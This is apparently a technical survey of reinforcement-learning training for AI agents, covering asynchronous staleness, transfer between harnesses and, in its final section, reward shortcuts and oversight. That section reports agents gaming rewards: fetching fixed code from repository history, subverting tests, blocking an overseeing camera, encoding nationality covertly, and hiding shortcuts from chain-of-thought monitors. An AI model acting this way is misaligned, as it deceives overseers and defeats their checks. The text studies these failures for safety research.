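A synchronous trainer waits for every episode in a batch to finish before it updates the model. Asynchronous trainers avoid the wait by generating episodes and updating the model at the same time. In the Arctic-SWE experiments, an update eventually took 11.6 minutes, so a two-hour episode would span about ten versions of the model.

*MOLT* (2026), a training framework, briefly pauses generation to load the new weights and then continues any half-written responses, so a single response can mix tokens from different versions of the model. He et al. let current calls finish and hold back new ones until the update is done, so each response comes from one version, though an episode may still include several. Their method ran about twice as fast as synchronous training.

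To correct for the change, the trainer can use the importance sampling described earlier, which multiplies each token's term by an importance weight:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid p)}{\mu(a \mid p)}$$

Here $a$ is the token, $p$ is everything before it, and $\mu$ is the policy that generated the token. This corrects the probability of each token in its context, but not how often that context occurs (Hu, Zhang et al., *FlashREINFORCE*, 2026).

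Suppose an older version of the model opened the right file half the time, and the current version does so 90% of the time. In half of the old episodes, the second prompt contains the wrong file. Weighting only the second response doesn't change that proportion, so training puts too much emphasis on recovering from a mistake the model now seldom makes. Including the first call's weight corrects this. That weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the right file and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the wrong one, which gives the current model's 90:10 split.

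A full correction multiplies the weights of all the earlier calls, and over a long episode the product becomes unstable. Suppose each call's weight is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. After 100 calls the product still averages 1, but it is 0.13 if half the weights are high, 7.5 if 60 are high, and 0.002 if 40 are high. The variance is $1.04^{100} - 1$, or about 50. Because a few episodes dominate the average, a thousand old episodes then provide roughly as much information as 20 fresh ones.

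Trainers therefore usually weight each token separately and limit how far the policies can drift apart. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, describes discarding samples more than one update old and keeping the weights between 0.2 and 5. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ignore tokens whose weights fall outside a set range (0.2 to 4 for coding). Hu and colleagues drop a whole episode if its tokens drift too far on average, because ignoring one token does not change the context of the others. They show that the remaining error is at most proportional to the square of the total drift. If the drift per token stays the same, doubling the length of an episode quadruples this bound.

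### Keeping an episode's samples in one update

Even fresh episodes can become stale during training. Suppose summaries split an episode into three samples, and the trainer uses them in three successive updates. The first update changes the model, so the second sample's importance weights no longer start at 1, and clipping may remove some of its tokens. Parts of the same episode then count differently only because of the order in which the trainer used them. The rule from He and colleagues mentioned earlier prevents this by keeping an episode's samples in one update. It does not correct for changes to the model's weights while the episode was running, and retokenization can add another mismatch.

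*T²PO* (2026) accepts some of this staleness and splits episodes into single turns. On WebShop, training remained largely stable when the researchers varied the number of episodes generated for each update. WebShop tasks are short, so the result may not apply to coding tasks that last for hours.

### Limiting the drift towards quick tasks

If an asynchronous trainer takes whichever episodes finish first, short and easy tasks dominate its early batches, and hard ones cluster in later batches. MiniMax says this shift makes optimization unstable. In Forge, the trainer can take finished episodes only from a window at the front of the queue, for example the oldest 30 in a queue of 100. The window moves forward only after the trainer takes the episode at the front.

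Suppose the queue holds 100 tasks that alternate between one hour and five minutes, starting with a one-hour task, and all of them start together. Without the window, the trainer could use all 50 short tasks before the first long one finished. With a window of 30, it can use only the 15 short tasks in the window and must then wait for the long task at the front. A frozen episode at the front would block the queue indefinitely, so this method still needs a timeout. MiniMax reports no measurements comparing training with and without the window.

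GRPO adds another delay because it needs the whole group before it can compute an advantage. If 5% of episodes are very slow, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one. Age limits can also waste a lot of data. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes an optional filter that removes the whole group if one episode is too old. If a random 10% of episodes were too old, only 43% of groups of eight would be kept. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* reduces such losses by using the oldest eligible episodes first.

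### Measurements of stale data in agent training

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool in up to eight model turns each. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, taken at each method's best checkpoint in the first 300 steps.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Synchronous | 45.1% |
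| Asynchronous, no filter | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, rejecting the oldest episodes | 45.8% |
| Asynchronous, rejecting by age and policy drift | 47.9% |

Both filters reject episodes only when too many finished ones are waiting, so the trainer uses the rest sooner. But rejecting by age alone, like discarding timeouts, can bias training against harder problems, because the problems that the model solved less often tended to have older episodes. The method in the last row reduces this bias. It gives less weight to the age an episode gained during generation if the current model still assigns similar probabilities to the episode's early tokens.

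In coding, much of the staleness came from poor load balancing. Liu and colleagues found one model server handling 186 requests at once while the others had 8. Slow episodes on the busy server held up their groups, and the trainer dropped any episode more than four updates old. Spreading the work evenly cut these drops from 27 to 0.8 per update and the average lag from 3.1 to 2.0 updates. Together with more consistent numerical precision and recomputing cached model states after each update, this raised success on the 160 training tasks from around 80% to 93–96%. The experiment does not isolate the effect of lag. Recipes without the raw-output check still collapsed after these fixes, so stale data was not the only problem.

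Other experiments suggest that a policy-gradient trainer can tolerate several updates of lag if it controls the drift. In Hou and colleagues' asynchronous runs, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while GRPO that ignored tokens with extreme weights remained stable. Hu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to use Python for mathematics. Their method scored 67.1% with a lag of about eight updates, while GRPO scored 60.3% with a lag of about one, but the methods also differed in other ways.

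Tolerance of old policies also depends on the learning algorithm. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. With half of the policies fresh and the rest up to 128 updates old, the method reached 66.4% on WebShop, compared with 72.7% when training was synchronous.

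The learning rate also matters because it determines how much each update changes the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on single-response tasks. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between weight transfers to the generating model, so doubling that number roughly halved the rate. In runs that remained unstable, halving the learning rate only doubled the time to collapse. A short test can therefore make an unstable setting look safe, and settings for agent training may need to be tested for the full intended length of the run.

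## Training in one harness and deploying in another

The derivation that lets the trainer ignore the harness assumes the harness stays the same. Every prompt, tool result and stopping decision in the training data comes from that harness, so training raises the success rate in that harness. If a company then runs the model in another harness or updates the current one, the policy faces a different environment.

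Let $J_H(\theta)$ be the expected return of a model with weights $\theta$ in harness $H$. A small training step of size $\eta$ in $H$ changes the return in another harness $H'$ by about

$$J_{H'}(\theta + \eta\,\nabla J_H) - J_{H'}(\theta) \approx \eta\;\nabla J_{H'}(\theta)\cdot\nabla J_H(\theta)$$

A training step helps in both harnesses if their gradients point in broadly the same direction. Learning to read a failing test before editing probably helps in both, but learning to name an argument `path` does not help in a harness that calls it `file`, and may do harm.

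### What can change

| Part of the harness | In training | In deployment | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and formats | Separate tools for reading and editing | One tool that takes a patch | The harness rejects the model's calls |
| What each prompt shows | The list of changed files at every step | Only the latest output | The model never asks for the list |
| How the history is cut | Full history | A summary every 20 calls | The model relies on output that has gone |
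| When a run stops | After 200 turns | After 50 turns | The run ends before the fix |

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes similar problems in training coding models. If the format for tool calls changes, the harness fails to parse more of them. If the harness arranges the history in a different order, the model behaves worse. If the training harness always told the model when to reflect and when to stop, the model may fail to plan without those cues. The report gives no measurements of these effects.

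Training can also give the same model different habits in different harnesses. When Du and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model in the OpenHands harness, the average episode grew from 47 to 83 turns, and the average response text from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. On the same tasks in Claude Code, the text grew only from 41,000 to 51,000 tokens. A model that averages 83 turns after training would often reach the turn limit in a harness that allows 50.

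### How much of a gain is learning the interface

Xu and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, each in a different coding harness. Each copy made one pass through 293 repair tasks. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified, with each copy tested in its own training harness.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
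| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Before training, the model solved about 34% of the tasks in either Qwen Code or Pi, so it could already fix many of these bugs. Xu and colleagues attribute its low score in Codex to unfamiliarity with that harness's tool protocol, context management and way of submitting patches. Even after training, the copy trained in Codex solved fewer tasks there than the untrained model did in Pi. The whole gain could therefore come from learning to operate Codex rather than from getting better at fixing bugs.

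To separate the two effects roughly, suppose that the success rate in Codex equals the chance of operating the harness properly times the success rate in Pi. This assumes that bugs are no harder to fix in Codex once the model can operate it. If bug-fixing ability did not change, the chance of operating Codex properly rose from 11% to 77%. If bug-fixing improved as much as it did in Pi, the chance rose from 11% to 65%, which still accounts for about 18.5 of the 22.6 points.

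Running the Codex-trained copy in Pi would be a better test, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing this. A score near 40% would suggest that the copy had become better at fixing bugs, while a score near 34% would suggest that it had mainly learned to work in Codex. Their smaller gains are also uncertain because this benchmark's standard error is about 3 points. The gain in Qwen Code, for example, is three tasks out of 500.

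Du and colleagues found less variation with their larger model. Its success rate rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. As in the Polar experiment, the model gained most in the harness where it started lowest, as one would expect if part of the gain came from learning the interface. But each result again came from a separate training run, tested in the same harness used for training.

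Du and colleagues also tested one finished model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, in all three harnesses. It scored 3.4 points higher than the model it started from in Claude Code and 4.2 points higher in OpenCode, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. They take this as a sign that gains are specific to a harness. The evidence is weak, since the standard error of each difference is again about 3 points and the model improved in two of the three harnesses.

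### Changing the tools or the prompts after training

Commercial harnesses differ in many ways at once. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) varied such differences separately in ALFWorld. They built three harnesses and turned ALFWorld's text actions into tool calls, so that "go to drawer 1" became `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`.

| Harness | Description of each tool | Added to the history at each step |
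|---|---|---|
| Sparse | One line | Nothing |
| Middle | One line | The tools that currently work |
| Rich | When the tool works and how it fits with others | The tools that currently work and the object the agent is carrying |

After training the model in one harness, they changed the tool format but kept the harness at the same level of detail. A mild change renamed the tools and their arguments. A stronger one also merged the 13 tools into five, so the example became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new tools in both cases.

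Models trained in the sparse harness handled the renaming but not the merged tools. GRPO training in that harness lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on tasks with the merged tools from 13.5% to 2.7%.

GiGPO, which adds step-level credit, did not prevent this. The table shows what happened when models trained with GiGPO switched to the merged tools.

| Harness | Fall in success rate | Calls in an invalid format |
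|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 47.8 points | 81.2% |
| Middle | 45.2 points | 75.1% |
| Rich | 17.3 points, from 86.9% to 69.6% | 4.3% |

The models from the sparse and middle harnesses often called tools that existed in neither format, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`. In the rich harness, the model usually got the format right, but about a third of its correctly formatted calls were impossible when it made them.

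Kim and colleagues conclude that training in an informative harness makes a model more robust. But the test also used the informative harness, so its fuller tool descriptions may have helped during the test rather than during training. Testing the model trained in the sparse harness with those descriptions and the merged tools would separate the two explanations. The list of working tools also comes from the simulator, and a real code repository has no equivalent.

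In tests with the original tool format, this kind of late addition worked poorly. With Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO, a model trained in the sparse harness and then moved to the rich one scored 22.5 points lower than a model trained in the rich harness from the start. For the middle harness the gap was 20.7 points. The sparse harness never included the extra information, so the model had no chance to learn how to use it.

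Further training in the new harness closes part of the gap. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness, scored 67.6% when moved to the rich one. Training it there for another 20% of the original budget raised the score to 75.9%. Training in the rich harness from the start gave 82.1%, with less total training. A developer who plans to improve a harness should therefore do so before training, if possible.

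Removing help after training can also lower performance, depending on the kind of help. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model while other models wrote task-specific advice for it and improved its tools and hooks (code that the harness runs automatically at set points). The gains from the advice remained after its removal, since a model can absorb advice into its weights. Removing the tools and hooks lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage points, because a model can't replace code that does part of its work.

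### Training in several harnesses

The obvious remedy is to train in more than one harness. Yu and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw (a harness for personal assistants), ZeroClaw (a lighter version of OpenClaw) and Codex. They trained one version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only in ZeroClaw and another in all three harnesses, using the same tasks and recipe. The table gives success rates on ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as reading email and updating support tickets.

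| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training only in ZeroClaw improved scores in the two unseen harnesses, but much less than in ZeroClaw itself. It raised the Codex score by 4.6 points, compared with 20.3 when training also included Codex. Mixed training also led to a slightly higher score in ZeroClaw, despite using fewer ZeroClaw episodes.

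Some of what a model learns in ZeroClaw may not be useful in other harnesses. Yu and colleagues found that in ZeroClaw, reinforcement learning had reduced the mixed model's use of general shell commands from 22.6% to 13.9% of tool calls, in favour of dedicated tools for each service. OpenClaw and Codex don't easily accept such tools, so the researchers had to describe them in instruction files instead.

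The gains in the table also include the effect of supervised training on a stronger model's successful episodes. In Codex, supervised training raised the mixed model's score from 12.2% to 21.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 32.5%. Yu and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the ZeroClaw-only model, so the table doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the transfer.

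*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study, found much smaller effects. The researchers collected 5,543 episodes on 183 tasks in four harnesses (Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent). They first gave Qwen3-8B supervised training on successful episodes, then used the collected episodes for reinforcement learning. They made two versions that differed only in how they grouped rewards. One compared each attempt with others on the same task in the same harness, and the other compared it with attempts on that task in all four harnesses.

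On SWE-bench Verified, the average success rate in the four harnesses was 5.70% before reinforcement learning. It rose by 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 points with pooled groups. The interval for the larger gain, corrected for multiple comparisons, runs from −0.21 to 1.75 points. In a fifth harness that neither version had trained in, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither of them significant.

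The choice of harness mattered much more. Averaged over all the model versions, success ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points. A second model, Seed-Coder-8B, produced no patches in OpenHands or Qwen Code, because all 1,000 of its episodes in each ended in a harness error.

### Comparing attempts within or across harnesses

Suppose a model solves a task in all four attempts in harness A and in none of its four attempts in harness B. If the attempts are grouped by harness, all rewards within a group are equal, so every advantage is zero. If all eight attempts form one group, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each attempt in A gets an advantage of +1 and each attempt in B gets −1.

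In Le and colleagues' data, 55.1% of episodes had an advantage of zero when groups were separate, and none did when groups were pooled. They describe pooling as adding a learning signal without adding data, but in this example the extra nonzero advantages carry no information about how to respond. The trainer chooses the harness, so the policy cannot switch from B to A. Every response in B leads to failure, so no response deserves more blame than another.

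The average update from each harness is therefore zero, as in the earlier case of equal rewards. The update from a single batch still makes the responses sampled in A more likely and those sampled in B less likely, but these changes are noise.

Pooling also adds noise in less extreme cases. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10%, a shared baseline of 0.5 gives every attempt a squared advantage of 0.25, while separate baselines of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce the average to 0.09. The shared baseline therefore makes the noise almost three times as large, before any division by the standard deviation. Pooling does make the baseline more reliable because it averages more attempts, but Le and colleagues already had about eight attempts per task in each harness.

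There is thus little theoretical reason to expect pooling to perform better, and it didn't do so consistently. Over three training seeds, its lead in the unseen harness averaged 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.72. According to Le and colleagues, HarnessX pools episodes on the same task across successive versions of the harness and model, while another system, ClawGym II, uses a separate group for each task and harness.

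### How far the null result goes

Le and colleagues' study is weak evidence that gains fail to transfer. With eight attempts per task, it could reliably detect only changes of about one point or more in the unseen harness. The gains in the training harnesses were smaller than that, so the study would probably have missed even complete transfer.

The training also changed the model very little. The importance weights stayed close to 1, averaging between 0.996 and 0.999. In each harness, the model's mix of searching, editing and testing was almost the same before and after reinforcement learning. The smallest difference in this mix between two harnesses was at least 59 times the largest change from training.

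Fixed data may be part of the reason, because the model never tried out what it had learned. One additional run collected new episodes halfway through, but it scored only 0.13 points higher than the fixed-data version in the unseen harness, well within the margin of error. An 8-billion-parameter model that solves about 6% of tasks may also be too weak to benefit much. Since the study had no version trained in a single harness, it can't show whether training in several helped.

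The large spread between harnesses may not hold for stronger models either. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses with two models on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, but tokens per solved task varied 40-fold.

Yu and colleagues' results are more encouraging because their model changed a lot and they compared training in one harness with training in several. But they used different tasks and a larger model, collected fresh episodes during reinforcement learning, and reported no error bars. The two studies are compatible if training in several harnesses mainly teaches a model to operate those harnesses and helps less with others.

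### Using other harnesses only where the first one fails

A fixed mixture runs some episodes in other harnesses even on tasks the model can already learn from in its own. *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses other harnesses only for tasks the model fails in the original one. The method first creates a pool of variants of the original harness, each designed to repair certain failures. During training, the model attempts each task eight times in the original harness. If all eight attempts fail, it tries once in each of eight variants, and the trainer uses those attempts instead.

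If the model almost never solves a task in its original harness, the policy gradient there is close to zero. A variant of the harness that provides the help the original lacks can make success common enough to learn from, and some of what the model learns may transfer to the original harness. The table gives the average success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model, always tested in the original harness.

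| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym (coding) | DBBench (databases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| GRPO in the original harness | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Fixed mixture with Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Fixed mixture with four variants | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Extra attempts in the original harness | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Rescue in the variants | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

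The fixed mixtures scored below ordinary GRPO on two of the three benchmarks. Rescue also beat making extra attempts in the original harness, so the gain did not come just from retrying failed tasks. Each rescue group pools eight harnesses, which adds noise, but the successes it finds evidently outweigh the noise.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the models in Claude Code and OpenClaw on AppWorld and SWE-Gym. The rescue-trained model had the highest success rate in every case, higher even than the model trained partly in Claude Code. It still scored lower in both new harnesses than in its original one.

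### Claims of broad generalization

Companies have trained models on far larger mixtures of harnesses. MiniMax reports using hundreds of types of harness and thousands of tool formats, and says this lets its M2.5 model generalize across harnesses. Its description of the training gives no scores for a harness left out of training, so readers can't tell whether the model would do as well in an unfamiliar one. The KwaiKAT Team varies tool formats, context management and control flow, but compares its model with others in Claude Code, which it also used in training.

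Variety also depends on how the harnesses differ. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in small harnesses built from interchangeable prompts, tools and context managers, which let developers change one mechanism at a time. The paper criticizes commercial products for surrounding the agent's loop with safeguards and steering the model with many instructions. According to Le and colleagues, Kimi K3 is also trained with varied harness configurations.

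*HarnessBandit* (2026) chooses a harness for each training batch based on whether attempts in it produce differing rewards and whether the resulting update points in a direction that also helps in other harnesses. The second criterion is the gradient product from the start of this section, so it addresses transfer directly, but only among the harnesses in the pool.

### How to test transfer

A score in the training harness can't show transfer, and neither can a single score in a new one. Let $\theta_0$ be the model before training, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ the versions trained in harnesses A and B on the same tasks with the same number of episodes. The share of B's possible gain that training in A provides is

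$$\frac{J_B(\theta_A) - J_B(\theta_0)}{J_B(\theta_B) - J_B(\theta_0)}$$

With the mixed version in place of $\theta_B$, this ratio for Yu and colleagues' models is 4.6/20.3 (23%) in Codex and 3.3/9.5 (35%) in OpenClaw. The ratio means little when the denominator is small, as it would be in Le and colleagues' study. To test a mixture, the developer should leave each harness out of training in turn and compare the results with a version trained in a single harness for the same total number of episodes.

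The developer can then change one part at a time to help locate the problem, for example by renaming the tools, shortening the history or lowering the turn limit. Counting rejected tool calls separately from failed tasks shows, as it did in ALFWorld, whether the model can't operate the harness or can't solve the task. Harness crashes and server errors need a third category.

The test also has to be large enough. A single run on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified can't reliably detect a 3-point transfer gain. Testing both models on the same tasks and running each task several times reduces the uncertainty.

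Before release, the developer should run both the trained and the original model in the exact harness that customers will use. If the trained model does worse, as happened with the merged tools in ALFWorld, brief further training in that harness may recover some of the loss.

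## Reward shortcuts and what they mean for oversight

A model can also score well in its training harness without having learned the task. An outcome reward makes everything the model did beforehand more likely, so training reinforces a shortcut that passes the tests just as it would a real fix.

### A coding agent that looked up the answer

In some episodes, the coding agent that He and colleagues trained with Agent Lightning v1.0 used its command line to fetch a correct version of the code instead of working out the repair. Its tasks came from public Python repositories with bugs added, so a correct version already existed in the repository's history or on the internet. If the hidden tests then passed, every call in the episode received credit, including those that fetched the code.

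Suppose the policy tries such a shortcut with probability $x$, the shortcut always works, and honest attempts succeed with probability $p$. The success rate is $x + (1-x)p$, which rises by $1-p$ per unit of $x$, so the pressure toward the shortcut is greatest on tasks the model cannot otherwise do. If honest attempts always fail and the model tries the shortcut 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. The other groups have no effect on the update, so the model learns only the shortcut from the task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common.

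He and colleagues used AI agents to search the recorded episodes for problems and found several shortcuts. As safeguards, they then disabled Git (the program that manages a repository's history), hid its files from the agent, and blocked network access except to approved services.

These safeguards removed the shortcut's reward but left the credit rule unchanged. If a failed attempt at the shortcut doesn't affect the rest of the episode, its average advantage is now zero, so training neither reinforces nor removes the habit. A model that learned the shortcut earlier may keep trying it, and may succeed in a deployed harness with network access. Restarting training from a version saved before the shortcut appeared would be safer. He and colleagues don't report how often the agent took shortcuts, whether it kept trying after the fix, or whether the tests on SWE-bench Verified ran under the same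 restrictions.

A developer could instead leave the route open and give a reward of 0 whenever a detector flags the shortcut. But if the detector catches 90% of cases, the shortcut still earns a reward 10% of the time. On any task the model solves honestly less often than that, the shortcut earns more than honest work. Training then favours whatever the detector misses. Blocking the route avoids this problem, but the developer has to know about the route and may also block legitimate work, such as reading a file's history to find out when a bug appeared.

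A coding agent that OpenAI trained found two reward shortcuts that worked in nearly all its training environments. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs was very successful at flagging its attempts to subvert the tests.

### How far back credit reaches

Episode-level credit also rewards calls that only prepare a shortcut. Suppose an agent writes tests for a function and then writes the function. A judge scores the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the function's reward is the share of those tests it passes.

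| First call | Judge's score | Later reward | Credit from the whole episode | Credit from one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Easy tests score 0.4 higher when credit comes from the whole episode, because they make the second call easier. The model loses this incentive to write easy tests when credit comes from one step, since the two choices then score the same.

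Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this idea. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Let $r_t$ be the reward for call $t$, and let $q_t$ be an overseer's prediction of how much the call will help later. The two methods weight the response as follows:

$$\text{ordinary training: } \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + q_t$$

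Under MONA, the model can still carry out long plans, but its incentive to prepare for later steps comes from the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the model then has no incentive to use a call to influence later states or rewards. The model can still gain by winning approval it doesn't deserve, and MONA doesn't address shortcuts that fit into a single call. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid longer shortcuts, which the model might pursue for reasons other than the training reward.

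They tested the method in three environments, the first two with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | What ordinary training taught |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Varied tests, and code that solves the problem | Correct but very easy tests |
| Loan decisions | Rewrite the application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Text that does not mention nationality but still reflects it |
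| Camera Dropbox, a grid game | Push one box into a hole | Block the camera that would end the game, then push in two boxes |

MONA avoided the shortcut in all three environments. In the coding environment, over ten seeds, it earned a lower measured reward than ordinary training but did better on held-out tests. In the loan data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The MONA agent got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

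Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's prediction with a measured outcome. A frozen model made the loan decision from the agent's rewritten text, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent learned the shortcut again, because its text could influence the frozen model too.

That result matters for the step-level methods described earlier, because critics, comparisons between visits to the same state, and branches from a saved state all score a call using what happened afterwards. They assign credit more precisely, but a call that prepares a shortcut can still receive part of the shortcut's reward. ProCAP's judge also fails MONA's condition that approval must not depend on an action's observed consequences, because it reads each turn together with its result.

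### What limited credit costs

A MONA agent cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see the value of the strategy's early steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

MONA could have a serious drawback for a coding agent that gets a single test result at the end. Only the last call would receive credit from that result, and in the median task the agent uses that call just to report that the work is done. The earlier calls, which print the file, fix it and run the tests, would earn credit only through the overseer's approval.

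A compromise is to let credit reach back only a few calls. In Camera Dropbox, a longer reach helped when the overseer's predictions were noisy, but the shortcut returned when the reach was too long. Even with very noisy predictions, some intermediate settings gave good performance without the shortcut.

The experiments with language models had only two steps, and the researchers had told the coding model to write incorrect solutions so that training had something to improve. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they provide little evidence about episodes of 100 calls. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, unless even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

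Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a less reliable overseer. In the data released from the original experiment, the agent took the shortcut in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training. Under MONA, it never took the shortcut and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath replaced the original's exact overseer with classifiers trained to predict intended and unintended behaviour. The best run also avoided the shortcut, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. The agent may have avoided the shortcut only because it had learned very little.

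### Reasoning text is part of the action

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act. When the whole response is the action, this text is part of it. If $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the tool call or answer that follows, then

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid p_t) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid p_t) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_t, z)$$

and the same advantage multiplies the gradients of both terms. An outcome reward depends on the reasoning only through the actions it leads to. If two wordings of a plan lead to the same actions, they earn the same credit on average, even if one tells a human reader far more than the other.

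A judge that reads the reasoning can reward shortcuts differently depending on whether the reasoning mentions them. Suppose it catches 80% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of those it doesn't. If a caught shortcut earns 0 and any other earns 1, mentioned shortcuts average 0.2 and unmentioned ones 0.8. If honest work succeeds half the time, it averages 0.5, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts over both honest work and mentioned shortcuts. A judge that reads only the tool calls would score both kinds of shortcut alike. Any score computed from the whole response, such as the one in AgentOPSD, could also favour unmentioned shortcuts if the response includes reasoning.

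A small training run at Google, described in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, followed this pattern (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run put direct reward pressure on the model's reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is only one pair of runs, but the comparison isolates the effect of direct pressure fairly well. OpenAI had already recommended against strong pressure on reasoning because it can lead a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving (quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

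Developers have nevertheless applied such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function and affected three Claude models. OpenAI found that graders had read the reasoning during part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this happened in 1.5% of episodes.

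OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' rewards, and its measure of how easily monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is rare effects. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of 1,000 affected episodes and the grader penalized only those episodes, training could suppress the mentions without visibly changing either measure.

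### Whether outcome credit alone makes reasoning less informative

Removing the judge doesn't guarantee informative text. In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still let nationality influence its decisions without mentioning it. The reward for accurate decisions was evidently enough to teach the shortcut, and the model probably avoided mentioning nationality from the start.

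Broader studies have mixed results. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the largest models of the time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that reasoning can become more informative early in training with checkable rewards, but the effect depends strongly on the training data and its diversity.

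More recent results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning text contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes also help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects them to make more capable models harder to monitor. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

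These trends have several causes, so they don't show how much damage outcome credit does. Redwood Research suggests that training on earlier models' outputs, or changes to the reasoning caused by rewarding visible outputs, could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through other training. However, reasoning that predicts an answer well can still leave out why the model chose it.

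### What recorded calls can tell an auditor

The call records that the proxy collects for training are also useful for investigating a shortcut. An auditor can find the first call that requested a forbidden file and check exactly what information the model had then. If the developer has kept earlier versions of the model, the auditor can also find out when the shortcut became common by giving each version the recorded prompt many times, without running the harness.

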